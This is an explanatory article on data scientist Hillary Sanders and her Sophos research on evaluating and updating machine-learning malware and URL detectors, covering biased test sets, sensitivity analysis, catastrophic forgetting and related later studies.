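# Hillary Sanders: career and work on machine learning for malware detection

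## Her career and the work of a malware data scientist

Hillary Sanders is a data scientist who has worked on automatically detecting malware (malicious software) and the web addresses that spread it. She led the data science infrastructure group at Sophos, a security company. With Joshua Saxe, then the company's chief data scientist, she wrote the textbook *Malware Data Science* (2018). Her best-known work is a talk she gave in July 2017 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. She argued that published accuracy figures for security models are misleading and usually too high, because researchers test the models on data too similar to the training data.

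### Employers and job titles

The fullest known account of her career is the two-sentence author biography from *Malware Data Science*, published on 25 September 2018, which appears on booksellers' pages such as Managementboek's *Hillary Sanders*. Before Sophos, Sanders spent three years as a data scientist at Premise Data Corporation, a company that pays people to collect local data with their phones, and she created a recipe web app. The biography has no dates, so it is unclear which came first or whether they overlapped. Neither was security work, so on this record she came to malware from general data science.

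It is also unknown when Sanders joined Sophos, but she was there by 26 July 2017, the day of the Black Hat talk. *Garbage in, garbage out* (2017), a report on Sophos' news site Naked Security, introduced her as a Sophos data scientist, and the paper that accompanied the talk gives the same job title under her name. Her slides, also titled *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, give a fuller version, "Data Scientist - operations team lead". *Hillary Sanders*, an entry in the security conference database InfoconDB, lists her as part of the company's data science research group.

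By the following spring her title had changed. In a company interview, which a reseller reposted as The Tech Geeks' *Intercept X*, she called herself "the team leader of our data science infrastructure group" and said she developed the systems Sophos used to build and monitor its deep learning models. Sophos' *Articles Tagged deep learning* (2019), a listing of the company's posts, dates the interview to 12 March 2018. The book biography from that September describes her as leading "the infrastructure data science team", which developed the frameworks for building those models. The operations team of 2017 and the infrastructure group of 2018 were probably the same team, since monitoring models in use is operations work, but no source confirms this.

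Sophos had bought much of its machine learning shortly before the Black Hat talk. On 8 February 2017, it told the London Stock Exchange in *Acquisition of Invincea* (2017) that it had agreed to buy the software business of Invincea for $100 million in cash, and up to $20 million more if sales grew. Invincea was a firm of about 100 people in Fairfax, Virginia, whose product used neural networks to recognise malware. In the year to March 2016, it had revenue of $9.8 million and a pre-tax loss of $11.8 million. Sophos wanted the technology for its own endpoint products, the programs that protect individual computers. On 30 January 2018, it announced a version of one of them, Intercept X, that used deep learning (Sophos, 2018). Sanders gave her interview six weeks later to help explain it.

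Saxe had been chief data scientist at Invincea, according to Sophos' *Joshua Saxe*, and held the same title at Sophos when he and Sanders wrote the Black Hat paper. The book biographies, reprinted by the Australian bookshop Abbey's, describe him as a principal inventor of Sophos' neural-network malware detector. It is unclear whether Sanders also came to Sophos through Invincea. Her biography does not mention the firm, but neither does Saxe's in the same book, although he worked there.

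Harang (2019) described his job as leading most of the "new research" in the Sophos data science team, on projects of one to five researchers each. In October 2019 Konstantin Berlin, who had designed the company's URL detector with Saxe, spoke as director of Sophos AI, the group's later name. In a November 2021 conference announcement, Sophos (2021) listed Saxe as chief scientist and credited a software engineer, Awalin Sopan, with work that helped the group monitor dozens of models in the field. By then, at least, other people also worked on the monitoring that Sanders had described as part of her job in 2018.

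Her last known technical posts for Sophos date from 2021, when she wrote about how detectors forget old malware as they learn new malware. Patent Leaderboard's *Hillary Margaret Sanders* lists her as an inventor on a patent for incremental model updates. The patent was issued to Sophos on 26 November 2024, but patents are often issued years after filing, so the date does not show that she still worked there. An undated Sophos AI staff list does not include her, and no biography or profile found gives her education or any employer after Sophos.

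### Signatures and learned detectors

For decades security companies recognised malware mainly by signatures. A signature is a fixed pattern, such as a sequence of bytes in a file or characters in a web address (URL), that an analyst has picked out from known malware. In *Machine Learning*, a technical paper from the Sophos data science group, Schiappa applied this method to five malicious URLs that imitated Facebook. A rule that blocks every URL containing "facebook.com" catches only three of the five and also cuts customers off from Facebook. A narrower rule, which blocks "facebook.com" only when a period and more text directly follow it, catches two. Widening that rule to cover hyphens and other stray text catches three, and the remaining two need a second signature.

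Schiappa estimated that each signature took about five minutes to write and up to five more to check against harmless URLs, which came to twenty minutes for five addresses, with thousands more waiting. Hand-written rules are also easy to get wrong. The pattern printed in her paper permits a slash after the domain name, although her description rules one out, so it would match ordinary pages on Facebook's own site. Signatures also come late, because somebody has to report a malicious URL before an analyst can write a rule for it, and the rule can't protect customers who visit in the meantime.

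A learned detector uses a function that a computer fits to training examples, instead of rules written by an analyst. In her 2018 interview, Sanders described such models as very large, complex functions that take an input, such as a file, and return an output, such as whether the file is malicious.

Schiappa's toy URL detector first cuts each URL into overlapping three-character pieces, so that "https" becomes "htt", "ttp" and "tps". A hashing function, which always turns the same text into the same number, assigns each piece to one of 1,000 slots. The program counts the pieces in each slot, which turns the URL into a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units, combines these numbers using adjustable weights and produces a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the URL is malicious.

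At first the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are useless. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. For each example, Schiappa's loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If p is 0.7 for one URL, 0.6 for a second and only 0.2 for a third, a harmless URL that the model scored as malicious, the losses are 0.36, 0.51 and 1.61, and their average is 0.83. The third URL contributes most of it. The training program calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the average, makes those changes, and repeats this over the whole collection until the weights settle.

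A fitted network can score a URL that no analyst has ever seen, which is its main advantage over signatures. An analyst can read a signature and see what it will block, but nobody has written down the network's rule. The only practical way to learn how well the network works is to try it on examples and count the mistakes, so the result depends heavily on which examples are used.

### Training, test and deployment data

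The model learns from a training set of examples, each labelled 1 for malicious or 0 for harmless. Good scores on the training set prove little about how well the model will work, because a large network can fit the peculiarities of those examples and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. Deployment data are the files and URLs that arrive once customers use the product. Nobody has these in advance, so test accuracy is meant to serve as an estimate of accuracy on them.

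Sanders and Saxe (2017) begin *Garbage In, Garbage Out* with two reasons why training data in security are a poor stand-in for the data a model meets once deployed. First, the training data are already old by the time the model reaches customers, because attackers have changed their methods and the customers' own networks have changed too. Second, the developers often never had the right data. A company building a URL detector, for example, would like its customers' complete browsing histories, but privacy prevents it from having them all.

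Much of an infrastructure group's work is coping with these conditions. Sophos AI, on an undated page about its engineers, adds that labels come late. When a file first appears, it is usually impossible to tell whether it is malicious. Evidence builds up over days or months, and the label can change as it does, so the engineers never have a finished, correct data set from which to build a permanent model. They collect data from across the company, store it so that researchers can combine terabytes in new ways, retrain the models on fresh labels, release a dozen or more model updates a month, and monitor how the models perform in the field.

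Berlin (2019), in *Scalable Infrastructure for Malware Labeling and Analysis*, described billions of events a day, with the information about any one file scattered over several feeds and several months. Every new model meant quickly rescoring all the files. Berlin also listed a need to roll the records back to their state at the time of each event, which is necessary for a fair test. If a file looked harmless in March and analysts identified it as malware in May, a test of how a model would have done in March must not include the May information in the model's inputs.

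Neither page names Sanders, and they come from after or outside the period when she is recorded as leading the group, so they describe the kind of work her team did but not her own share in it. In her interview, she explained why Sophos thought the work worthwhile. She said the accuracy of older machine-learning methods soon levels off as the training set grows, while that of deep learning keeps rising with hundreds of millions of examples. She gave no figures, and the interview was promotion for Intercept X, but a company that believes this will want people who work full time on supplying training examples.

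### Detection rate, false positive rate and AUC

To act on a score between 0 and 1, the company has to choose a threshold, and the product then flags every item that scores at or above it. The detection rate is the share of malicious items that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them. Because a program that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, a detection rate means little without the false positive rate.

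A security product needs a very low false positive rate because harmless items vastly outnumber malicious ones. If an organisation's staff open a million harmless URLs and 1,000 malicious ones a day, a detector with a 1% false positive rate blocks 10,000 harmless pages daily. At 0.1%, the rate at which Sanders and Saxe compared their models, it still blocks 1,000, so half of its alarms are false even if it catches every malicious URL.

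The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, measures a model's performance without fixing a threshold. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. For a list of scores, this is the share of all malicious-harmless pairs in which the malicious item scores higher, with each tie counted as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means every malicious item scores above every harmless one.

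Sanders introduced her talk with four URLs and their scores, which are enough for a complete calculation.

| URL on the slides | True class | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation PayPal login page | malicious | .944780 |
| Program file on a domain of jumbled letters | malicious | .99981683 |
| Facebook's home page | harmless | .019367 |
| Cat picture on the image site Imgur | harmless | .008448 |

Two malicious and two harmless URLs make four pairs, each with one malicious and one harmless URL. The fake PayPal page and the program file both score above Facebook's home page and the cat picture, so all four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 4/4 = 1. The curve gives the same answer. As the threshold drops from 1, it passes both malicious scores before it reaches a harmless one, so the detection rate reaches 100% while the false positive rate is still zero, and the area under the curve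 fills the whole square. If Facebook's home page had scored 0.96, it would have ranked above the fake PayPal page but below the program file. Three of the four pairs would then be in order, and the AUC would be 0.75.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Later in the same slides, the fake PayPal page scores .999583 and Facebook's home page .001491, and the AUC for that pair is still 1. Dividing all four scores in the table by ten would not change the AUC either, but a product with its threshold at 0.5 would then catch nothing. AUC also covers the whole curve, including parts where the false positive rate is far too high for any customer to accept. Two models with nearly equal AUCs can therefore have very different detection rates at a false positive rate of one in a thousand, which is a reason to report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate as well, as Sanders and Saxe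 did.

Both measures depend on the examples used to calculate them. As Schiappa explained, developers choose the threshold that gives the false positive rate they want on the test set, but if customers' traffic differs from that set, so will the rate. The perfect AUC in the table is even weaker evidence than a test result, because the next slides show shortened versions of the same four URLs as the training data. For the test, Sanders used two other URLs, one malicious and one harmless, with scores of .99 and .01, and she put question marks under "Deployment Accuracy."

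## The 2017 experiment on training data

Sanders gave a 25-minute talk on the limits of test scores at Black Hat on 26 July 2017. She wrote in the abstract that virtually all published detection rates come from a single source of data, which researchers split into a training set and a test set. VirusTotal, a website that runs submitted files and URLs through dozens of security vendors' scanners, is a common source.

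### Why a held-out test overstates accuracy

Her argument starts from the two problems already described. Training data are old by the time customers use the model, and privacy often keeps developers from getting the most relevant data. Suppose a researcher collects URLs in January and sets aside a random tenth of them for testing. The same organisation collected and labelled the test and training URLs, which come from the same weeks and often from the same attacks. A model can score well by recognising one January attack, or some quirk in how the collector records URLs. Neither will help on a customer's network in April, so the score will usually overstate how well the model will work there.

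Sanders and Saxe thought deep learning was especially vulnerable to differences between the training data and real traffic. A deep network relies on a huge number of hidden features, and if the data differs even slightly, some of those features will make the model perform worse in use.

Sanders' conclusion is stronger in Sophos' report of the talk than in her slides. In the slides, she called the accuracy claimed by security researchers "misleading" and "generally biased in an overly optimistic direction". In the report, the claimed accuracy is "always wrong" and "almost always" too optimistic. The slides' version is easier to defend. The argument explains why scores tend to be too high, but a particular customer's traffic could still be easier than the test set.

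### Time-decay analysis

The remedy for old data is time-decay analysis, in which developers train a model on data up to some date and then measure its accuracy on each later period. Sanders gave an example with data from January to April in *How Bad Data Alters Machine Learning Results* (Sheridan, 2017), an interview published six weeks before the talk. A model trained on the data from before 1 February does well on January's data, but its accuracy starts to decay after that. If the developers had split the same four months at random, the training set would have included URLs from April, and they would have seen no decay.

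Sanders and Saxe recommended using these later scores to choose both the model and its training data, rather than using a random held-out set or k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k parts and tests on each in turn. The choice matters because the model that performs best in January may no longer do so in April.

The method requires past data that resemble what customers will send. Sanders said in the talk that developers with an unbiased sample of such data can simulate their model's errors in deployment. Without one, she thought they could not estimate those errors accurately, and the next best option was to find out how much the model's accuracy depends on the data's source.

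### Train/test sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis measures how much the output of a system changes when its inputs change. In this case the inputs are whole datasets. The procedure in the paper has four steps:

1. Collect several datasets of the same kind of item from the same period but from different sources. They should differ in the ways that customers' data might differ from the developers' own. If customers' URLs will all use one character encoding, for example, a source with another encoding should be left out.
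2. Split every dataset at the same date, with the earlier part for training and the later part for testing. The training sets should contain roughly equal numbers of malicious items, and likewise of harmless ones.
3. Train a model of the same design on each training set.
4. Test every model on every test set. With K sources, this gives a K × K table of scores.

The table below is invented for illustration and is not from the paper. It shows detection rates for three imaginary sources at the same false positive rate.

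| Test data | Trained on A | Trained on B | Trained on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Source B | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Source C | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| Average | 60% | 75% | 45% |

A conventional test would use only the three scores where the training and test sources match, and source A would rank first with 90%. But the model trained on A catches only 30% of the malicious items from source C, while the model trained on B scores between 70% and 80% on all three sources. Sanders and Saxe looked for training data that gave a high average and a low variance, so they would pick B. They also gave more weight to the test sets most like the expected deployment data, so A could still be the right choice for a company whose customers' traffic looks like source A.

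### The network and the three sources

The experiment used a URL detector that Saxe and Berlin had described a few months earlier in *eXpose* (2017), where they thanked Sanders for in-depth discussion of the URL results. The network works directly on the characters of a URL, up to 200 of them. It pads shorter URLs and cuts the beginning off longer ones, which can remove the domain name from very long URLs. Each character becomes a list of 32 numbers, which the network adjusts during training so that characters with similar roles get similar lists. Small pattern detectors then slide along the URL, 256 for each length from two to five characters. The network adds up each detector's responses, and its last layers turn the resulting 1,024 totals into the URL's score.

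Saxe and Berlin reported an AUC of 0.993 and a detection rate of 84% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, using only VirusTotal data, with test data newer than the training data. Sanders warned about this kind of single-source result, and this one came from her co-author, so the 2017 experiment was partly a check on Sophos' own work.

Sanders and Saxe trained the network on 10 million URLs from each of three sources. The first two were VirusTotal and Sophos' internal URL test data. The third combined CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, with PhishTank, a website where volunteers report phishing pages.

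| Source | Malicious URLs in training set | Test URLs, February–March 2017 | Labels and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 400,000 | 28,981,874 | Malicious if five or more vendors flagged the URL, harmless if none did; the rest discarded |
| Sophos internal | 400,000 | 3,812,130 | URLs and domains on Sophos' list of known safe sites removed |
| CommonCrawl and PhishTank | 17,893 | 18,141,565 | All CommonCrawl URLs assumed harmless, all PhishTank URLs malicious |

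The training URLs date from January 2017, but PhishTank had so few from that month that Sanders and Saxe added older ones. The paper gives no rule for labelling the Sophos URLs. The test dates are slightly uncertain, because the slides show test data running to April, with two of the three sets starting in January. Any January URLs in a test set would make that test easier, because they would come from the same month as the training data.

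### Results

The VirusTotal model was "dramatically better" than the other two at handling data from other sources. It did quite well on the CommonCrawl and PhishTank test set, and surprisingly well on the Sophos one. The Sophos model was by far the best on Sophos' own data but did poorly on the other two test sets. The model trained on CommonCrawl and PhishTank generalised badly, as the authors had expected.

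They also trained a fourth model on a random third of each training set, again 10 million URLs in total. On all three test sets, it came close to or beat the best single-source model.

Sanders and Saxe offered two explanations for VirusTotal's success but tested neither. Its data may contain patterns found in both of the other sources. Alternatively, the harmless URLs on VirusTotal may look more suspicious than average, presumably because people submit URLs that worry them, and training on these harder examples could help a model distinguish harmless URLs from malicious ones more precisely. In the abstract, Sanders and Saxe said they would examine which features the network detected in some datasets and missed in others, but the paper contains no such analysis.

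The practical conclusion was that Sophos might want to train on VirusTotal data even if it had every URL its customers had ever visited. Customers' past traffic is also only a sample of what they will visit later, and a model can fit it too closely.

### How much the experiment proves

The comparison between training sources is weaker than it looks. The method calls for similar numbers of malicious items, but two of the training sets had about 22 times as many as the third, PhishTank. In their earlier work, Saxe and Berlin filled half of every training batch with malicious URLs. If Sanders and Saxe did the same for as many batches, they used each PhishTank URL about 2,900 times and each malicious URL in the other sets about 130 times, which would make the model much more likely to memorise the PhishTank URLs. PhishTank also covers only phishing, while the other sources include other kinds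 of malicious URLs. Sanders and Saxe mentioned both the shortage and the narrow coverage. They could have controlled for the shortage by cutting the other two training sets down to 17,893 malicious URLs and training again, but the paper reports no such run.

Even with equal numbers, the sources would still differ in age, labelling and type of attack. *From Lab to Reality* (2025), which tested models that look for vulnerable code, found large and inconsistent drops between datasets and warned against blaming any single difference for them. Similarly, the 2017 experiment shows that the choice of source matters a great deal, but it does not show which property of a source is responsible.

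During the test period, vendors changed their verdicts on one popular domain with many URLs, so the labels changed and the VirusTotal model's AUC on its own test data fell sharply. Sanders and Saxe wrote that it would usually have been in the high 90s. They called the event somewhat rare and left it in. This was reasonable, since labels do change in practice, but a single domain had a large effect on the score for a test set of 29 million URLs.

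Discarding the URLs that one to four vendors flagged probably pushed the VirusTotal scores the other way. Saxe and Berlin had used the same rule because they thought uncertain labels would add noise to both training and testing. But the discarded URLs are probably the hardest to judge, and a detector in use can't skip them. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, later said researchers must not remove uncertain cases from test data, although they may clean the training data.

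The mixed model's success is also less surprising given that it was trained on all three sources, so it was never tested on an unfamiliar one. The result shows that one model can handle several known sources without losing much accuracy on any of them. To learn whether mixing helps with an unfamiliar source, Sanders and Saxe would have had to train on two sources and test on the third.

Finally, the spread of scores is weak evidence of accuracy on a customer's network. In her talk, Sanders called it "a sort of very rough 'confidence interval'", but a true confidence interval depends on random sampling, and these three sources were not a random sample of the places where the detector might run. The paper more cautiously treats the spread as a rough limit only if deployment data differ from the datasets less than the datasets differ from one another. This condition is sensible, but developers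 cannot check it without deployment data.

Sanders and Saxe described the method as "perhaps underutilized" and did not claim to have invented it. They cited earlier studies that had similarly varied a neural network's input features, including one on surviving injuries and one on wildfires. They saw their contribution as the results, which were specific to Sophos' URL model.

### Later research on biased evaluation

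Other researchers soon measured how much a test that ignores time can inflate results. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested two well-known detectors of Android malware on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They used the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. With the dates mixed, the detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. Trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. The second detector had the best published result, an F1 of up to 0.99, but did worst in the realistic, time-ordered test, while a neural network held up best over the two years. This change in ranking supports Sanders' advice to choose models by their scores on later data.

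Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test. All training data must predate the test data, the harmless and malicious items must come from the same period, and the test set must have a realistic share of malware. The third training set in the 2017 experiment broke the second rule because some of its PhishTank URLs were older than its CommonCrawl ones. Pendlebury and colleagues said that breaking this rule in training does not bias the test, but the model may learn irrelevant differences between the periods. They also left out apps that only a few vendors had flagged, about 13% of the collection they drew on, so their test, like the VirusTotal one, did not cover such cases.

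Arp and colleagues showed that a malware detector can score higher when its harmless and malicious examples come from different places. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and one Android detector caught 96% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, the detector caught 85%. In the first test, the address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store. A network trained on CommonCrawl and PhishTank could likewise learn to tell one collection from the other.

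Arp and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that unrepresentative data was at least partly a problem in 90% of them. They suggested that researchers who cannot sample the real distribution build several estimates of it and analyse each one separately, which is close to what Sanders and Saxe had done.

Unlike these studies, *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used data from customers' computers. It tested detectors that judge a program by what it does when it runs. Researchers normally train and test these detectors on recordings from a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious files, where they catch about 95% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. On recordings from customers' machines, the same kind of detector caught about 17%. Training on customers' data raised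 this to about 49%. Part of the gap arose because the malware in the customer data had already got past the vendor's other defences, so it was harder to detect. The result strongly supports Sanders' main claim, but it also shows a possible weakness in her remedy. If every source in a sensitivity analysis comes from a laboratory, the spread between their results may be far smaller than the drop in detection after deployment.

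Newer evidence on URLs supports the same conclusion. In *A New Dataset and Methodology for Malicious URL Classification*, Schvartzman, Sarussi and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on URLs first seen before September 2022 and tested them month by month on later ones. All of the detectors got worse over time. A network of roughly the same type as Sophos' had an AUC of 0.983 but caught only 52% of malicious URLs at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

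Privacy is also less of an obstacle than it was for Sanders and Saxe, at least for large vendors. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) took many of their harmless URLs from the anonymised browsing of more than six million users of the security product Webroot, which they considered more representative than Common Crawl. Their best model still raised mostly false alarms when phishing was as rare as it can be in practice. At a threshold that caught 90% of phishing pages, 97% of its alarms were correct when 24% of the pages were phishing, but only 9% were correct when 0.05% of the pages were phishing.

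The flaw has since appeared in tests of detectors for a new kind of threat. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied malicious "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend AI agents. They trained three simple text classifiers on a collection from several public sources. With a random split, the classifiers had F1 scores (averaged over the two classes) of 0.88 to 0.93, but only 0.65 to 0.67 on sources left out of training. The 2017 mixed model was never tested on sources left out of its training. Keeping near-copies of malicious skills out of the test set lowered the scores much less, so duplicates explain only a small part of the drop.

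The classifiers failed mostly through false alarms. On the new sources, the best one still caught 96% of malicious skills but flagged 62% of harmless ones, compared with 9% in the random split. Most of the false alarms came from a single source, and Wang and colleagues noted that their sources differ in several ways at once. Sanders and Saxe's measures could have missed a failure like this, because neither AUC nor a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate uses the same threshold on every test set.

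## The 2021 studies of updating and explaining detectors

Detectors lose accuracy as malware changes, so security companies have to keep updating them. In early 2021 Sanders published a comparison of ways to update a detector quickly without making it worse at catching older malware. In May she published a case study of why Sophos' URL detector gave high scores to particular malicious addresses.

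### Catastrophic forgetting

The most reliable way to update a detector is to train a new model from scratch on all the old and new data. At Sophos this took about a week, while an ideal update would take about an hour, according to *Catastrophic Forgetting Explained*, the company's summary of two blog posts by Sanders. Fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on only the new examples, is much faster. But this training doesn't reward the model for still recognising older malware, so its weights shift to suit the new examples and it gets worse at detecting the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

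Old malware still matters because attackers reuse it. Malicious documents, for example, were dormant for years until the Dridex malware revived them in 2014, and Sophos still counted them among its most wanted threats in 2021.

The first of the two posts dates from 2 February 2021, judging by the web address in *Information Security*'s trade-press account, *The realities of AI in cybersecurity* (2021). The fullest account of the work is a paper by Sanders and Harang (2023), *Catastrophic Forgetting in the Context of Model Updates*. When they put it online, they noted that they had written it in 2021 and that the state of the art had "improved a bit" since.

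Sanders and Harang used Sophos' detector for Windows program files, a neural network with five large layers, and twelve months of data with about four million training examples per month. They trained a base model on the first five months, then updated it four times, with one new month each time, always starting from the latest version. They used the last three months only for testing. Four updates in a row are a more realistic test than one, since a company has to keep updating its model and small losses in performance can add up. For comparison, they trained a model from scratch on the first nine months. A successful method would match that model with far less training.

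Sanders and Harang's main measure was the average AUC on test data from all twelve months. This favours methods that preserve what a model has already learned, because nine of those months fall within the training period. In 2017 Sanders had advised choosing models by their accuracy on data from after the training period, which here means only the last three months. She and Harang also reported results for the base, update and future months separately, so a company that cares more about new malware could weight them differently.

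### Holding the weights in place

Developers can limit forgetting by letting the model change less, for example by lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each example can move the weights. In Sanders' tests, the two lowest rates did well on older malware but relatively badly on newer malware. She and Harang got a similar result with L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss based on the squared distance between each weight's old and new values. This reduced both forgetting and learning, and no penalty strength came close to matching the model trained from scratch.

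Both methods restrain every weight equally, although some matter much more than others for recognising old malware. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) restrains the important weights more. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it at the AI company DeepMind. During an update, the training program minimises this loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_old,i)²

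- θ stands for all the model's weights, and θᵢ is the current value of weight number i.
- L_new(θ) is the ordinary loss on the new data.
- θ_old,i is the value that weight i had before the update.
- Fᵢ estimates how important weight i is for the old data. It comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in that weight.
- λ sets how much the old data count relative to the new.
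- Σᵢ means that the penalties for all the weights are added together.

If λ is 2 and an update moves two weights by 0.1 each, a weight with an F of 10 adds 0.1 to the loss, while one with an F of 0.1 adds only 0.001. Training will so leave the first weight near its old value unless moving it helps a lot with the new data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for more important weights.

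The penalty substitutes for the loss on the old data, which EWC does not require developers to keep. Kirkpatrick and colleagues justified it in terms of probability, treating the old weights as a prior belief that the new data revise. Sanders and Harang also derived it from a Taylor series. Near the old weights, the old-data loss is roughly its previous value, plus its slope times the shift in a weight, plus half its curvature times the shift squared. The previous value is a constant, so it does not affect training. The slope should be about zero, because earlier training brought the loss to a minimum. That leaves half the curvature times the squared shift, which is the EWC penalty with the curvature as F and λ as an adjustable strength.

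This version failed in practice because about a third of the curvature estimates were negative. A negative F rewards moving a weight away from its old value, so training kept pushing those weights further away and wrecked the model. Sanders and Harang had to use the average squared slope instead, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues had proposed partly because it is never negative. The two quantities are equal only under conditions that Sanders and Harang's network did not meet.

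Sophos said it had altered the original EWC formula to pull large models back more effectively, but did not explain how. Sanders and Harang's paper gives the standard loss and describes only one variant, the curvature version, so it is unclear what the alteration was.

EWC did better than L2 regularisation, "but not by an outstanding amount". This result was much weaker than that of Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind, who had used EWC to train a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, while keeping it accurate on the earlier ones. Sanders and Harang suspected that the approximations behind EWC become less accurate as models get larger and more complicated, but they did not test this.

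Another possible reason is how they calculated F. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared several methods on a series of image-recognition tasks. Accuracy was 84.9% with an exact calculation, between 83.3% and 83.8% with three common approximations, and 69.5% without EWC. A better calculation might therefore have helped Sanders and Harang a little, but in van de Ven's test the choice of method mattered far less than using EWC at all. He also found that the best λ can differ by orders of magnitude between methods, but this is less of a concern here because Sanders and Harang compared the best-performing version of each method.

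### Data rehearsal

Data rehearsal is simpler. Developers mix some old examples with the new ones during fine-tuning, so they have to keep old data, but a random sample is enough. Sanders tried mixes with 50%, 75% and 90% new samples. The 50% mix did well on older malware but was the worst of the three on newer malware. In general, results on old samples got worse as the share of new samples increased.

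At least part of this trade-off came from a fixed training budget. To compare methods fairly, Sanders and Harang first limited every pass through the data to four million examples, so a 50% mix could include only two million of the month's four million new ones. When they kept all the new examples and added four million old ones, the 50% mix did far better and had the best average AUC of the rehearsal runs, but training took twice as long. Adding EWC gave the best result of all and very nearly matched the model trained from scratch.

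They also tried training a separate model on each month and averaging the predictions, which did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

Sanders concluded that rehearsal was the best choice for Sophos in terms of detection rate and cost. EWC and a higher learning rate needed no old data and did better on future malware, but they were worse at detecting old malware. According to *Information Security*, rehearsal's weaker results on new malware were less worrying because faster training meant the next update would soon follow. This is a good argument for rehearsal over full retraining, but not over EWC or a higher learning rate, which also allow fast updates. The case for rehearsal over those two depends on how much a company values detecting old malware, and on rehearsal being easier to implement.

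The savings in the experiment also fell well short of the one-hour target. Each pass through nine months of data covers 36 million examples, 4.5 times as many as the eight million in an update with the larger 50% mix. If full retraining takes a week and time grows in proportion to the data, such an update would take about 37 hours. The saving would be greater for a company with many years of data, and smaller, more frequent updates would also be quicker. Sanders and Harang did not report training times in hours.

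Later studies of malware detectors also favour rehearsal. *Adapter-Based Few-Shot Continual Learning for Malicious Packet Recognition* (2026) reports that Rahman and colleagues tested a broad set of methods for preventing forgetting and found that many failed on malware. Replaying old data was useful, and more effective than penalising changes to the weights, as EWC does.

Sanders is a named inventor on Sophos patent US 12153677, titled "Incremental updates to malware detection models", according to Patent Leaderboard. The title fits the 2021 study but does not show which method the patent protects.

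### Malware that slips through again

An update can cause problems that customers would notice without changing a detector's average detection rate. If the updated detector misses 30 malicious files that it used to catch and catches 30 others that it used to miss, the rate stays the same, but 30 known threats can get through again. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) call this security regression in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*.

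They measured it with the negative flip rate, the share of items that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The positive flip rate is the share that the update corrects. If the old model was the best so far on the data, forgetting is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. In their example with ten items, one update causes one new error and corrects nothing, while another causes three new errors and corrects two. Forgetting is 10% in both cases, but the second update has three times as many negative flips.

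In the latest version of their paper, Ghiani and colleagues updated detectors every three months on 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019. The table gives a small neural network's results on past and current data. The last column is the share of malware that the previous model caught and the updated one missed.

| Update method | F1 score | Malware newly missed |
|---|---|---|
| New data plus all earlier data | 87.8% | 1.2% |
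| New data only | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| EWC | 84.5% | 3.4% |
| Rehearsal with 200 stored apps | 84.6% | 2.8% |
| Rehearsal and EWC | 84.5% | 2.6% |
| Rehearsal and a penalty on changed predictions | 85.6% | 1.0% |

The middle four rows are too close to rank because results varied by more than a percentage point between runs. Even training on all the data did not eliminate newly missed malware. With a simpler, linear model, the share of newly missed malware reached about 6%. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Understanding Regression in Continual Learning for Malware Detection*, it reached 15.8% after one update on new data alone.

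The penalty in the last row discourages outputs that differ from the old model's, especially where the old model was right. It greatly reduced the number of newly missed threats, but it also made the new model less likely to flag anything. Adding it to rehearsal lowered the overall detection rate from 83.2% to 81.9%.

Sanders and Harang's average AUC could not have revealed security regression, since it compares neither individual files nor decisions at a fixed threshold. Their rehearsal models may have shown less of it than the one in the table, because their training mixes contained 10% to 50% old samples, while the model in the table had only 200 stored apps and 5,000 new ones. Signatures also limit the damage by catching the exact files that analysts have already identified, though they can miss slightly modified copies.

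### Explaining single URLs with LIME

In *Killed By ML*, a post on Sophos' AI blog, Sanders examined why a model gives a particular item its score, which neither AUC nor a flip rate explains. Sophos was using seven models together to detect malicious URLs, and most of the models examined the content of web pages. She chose the one that reads only the characters of the URL, the same type of network she had used in 2017.

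The model had been trained only on URLs first seen before 5 October 2020. Sanders selected later URLs that Sophos' standard systems had at first let through and then blocked. She ran the model on a small random sample of these and discussed three that it caught. To explain the scores, she used LIME, a method that estimates how much each piece of an input contributed by removing pieces and measuring how the score changes.

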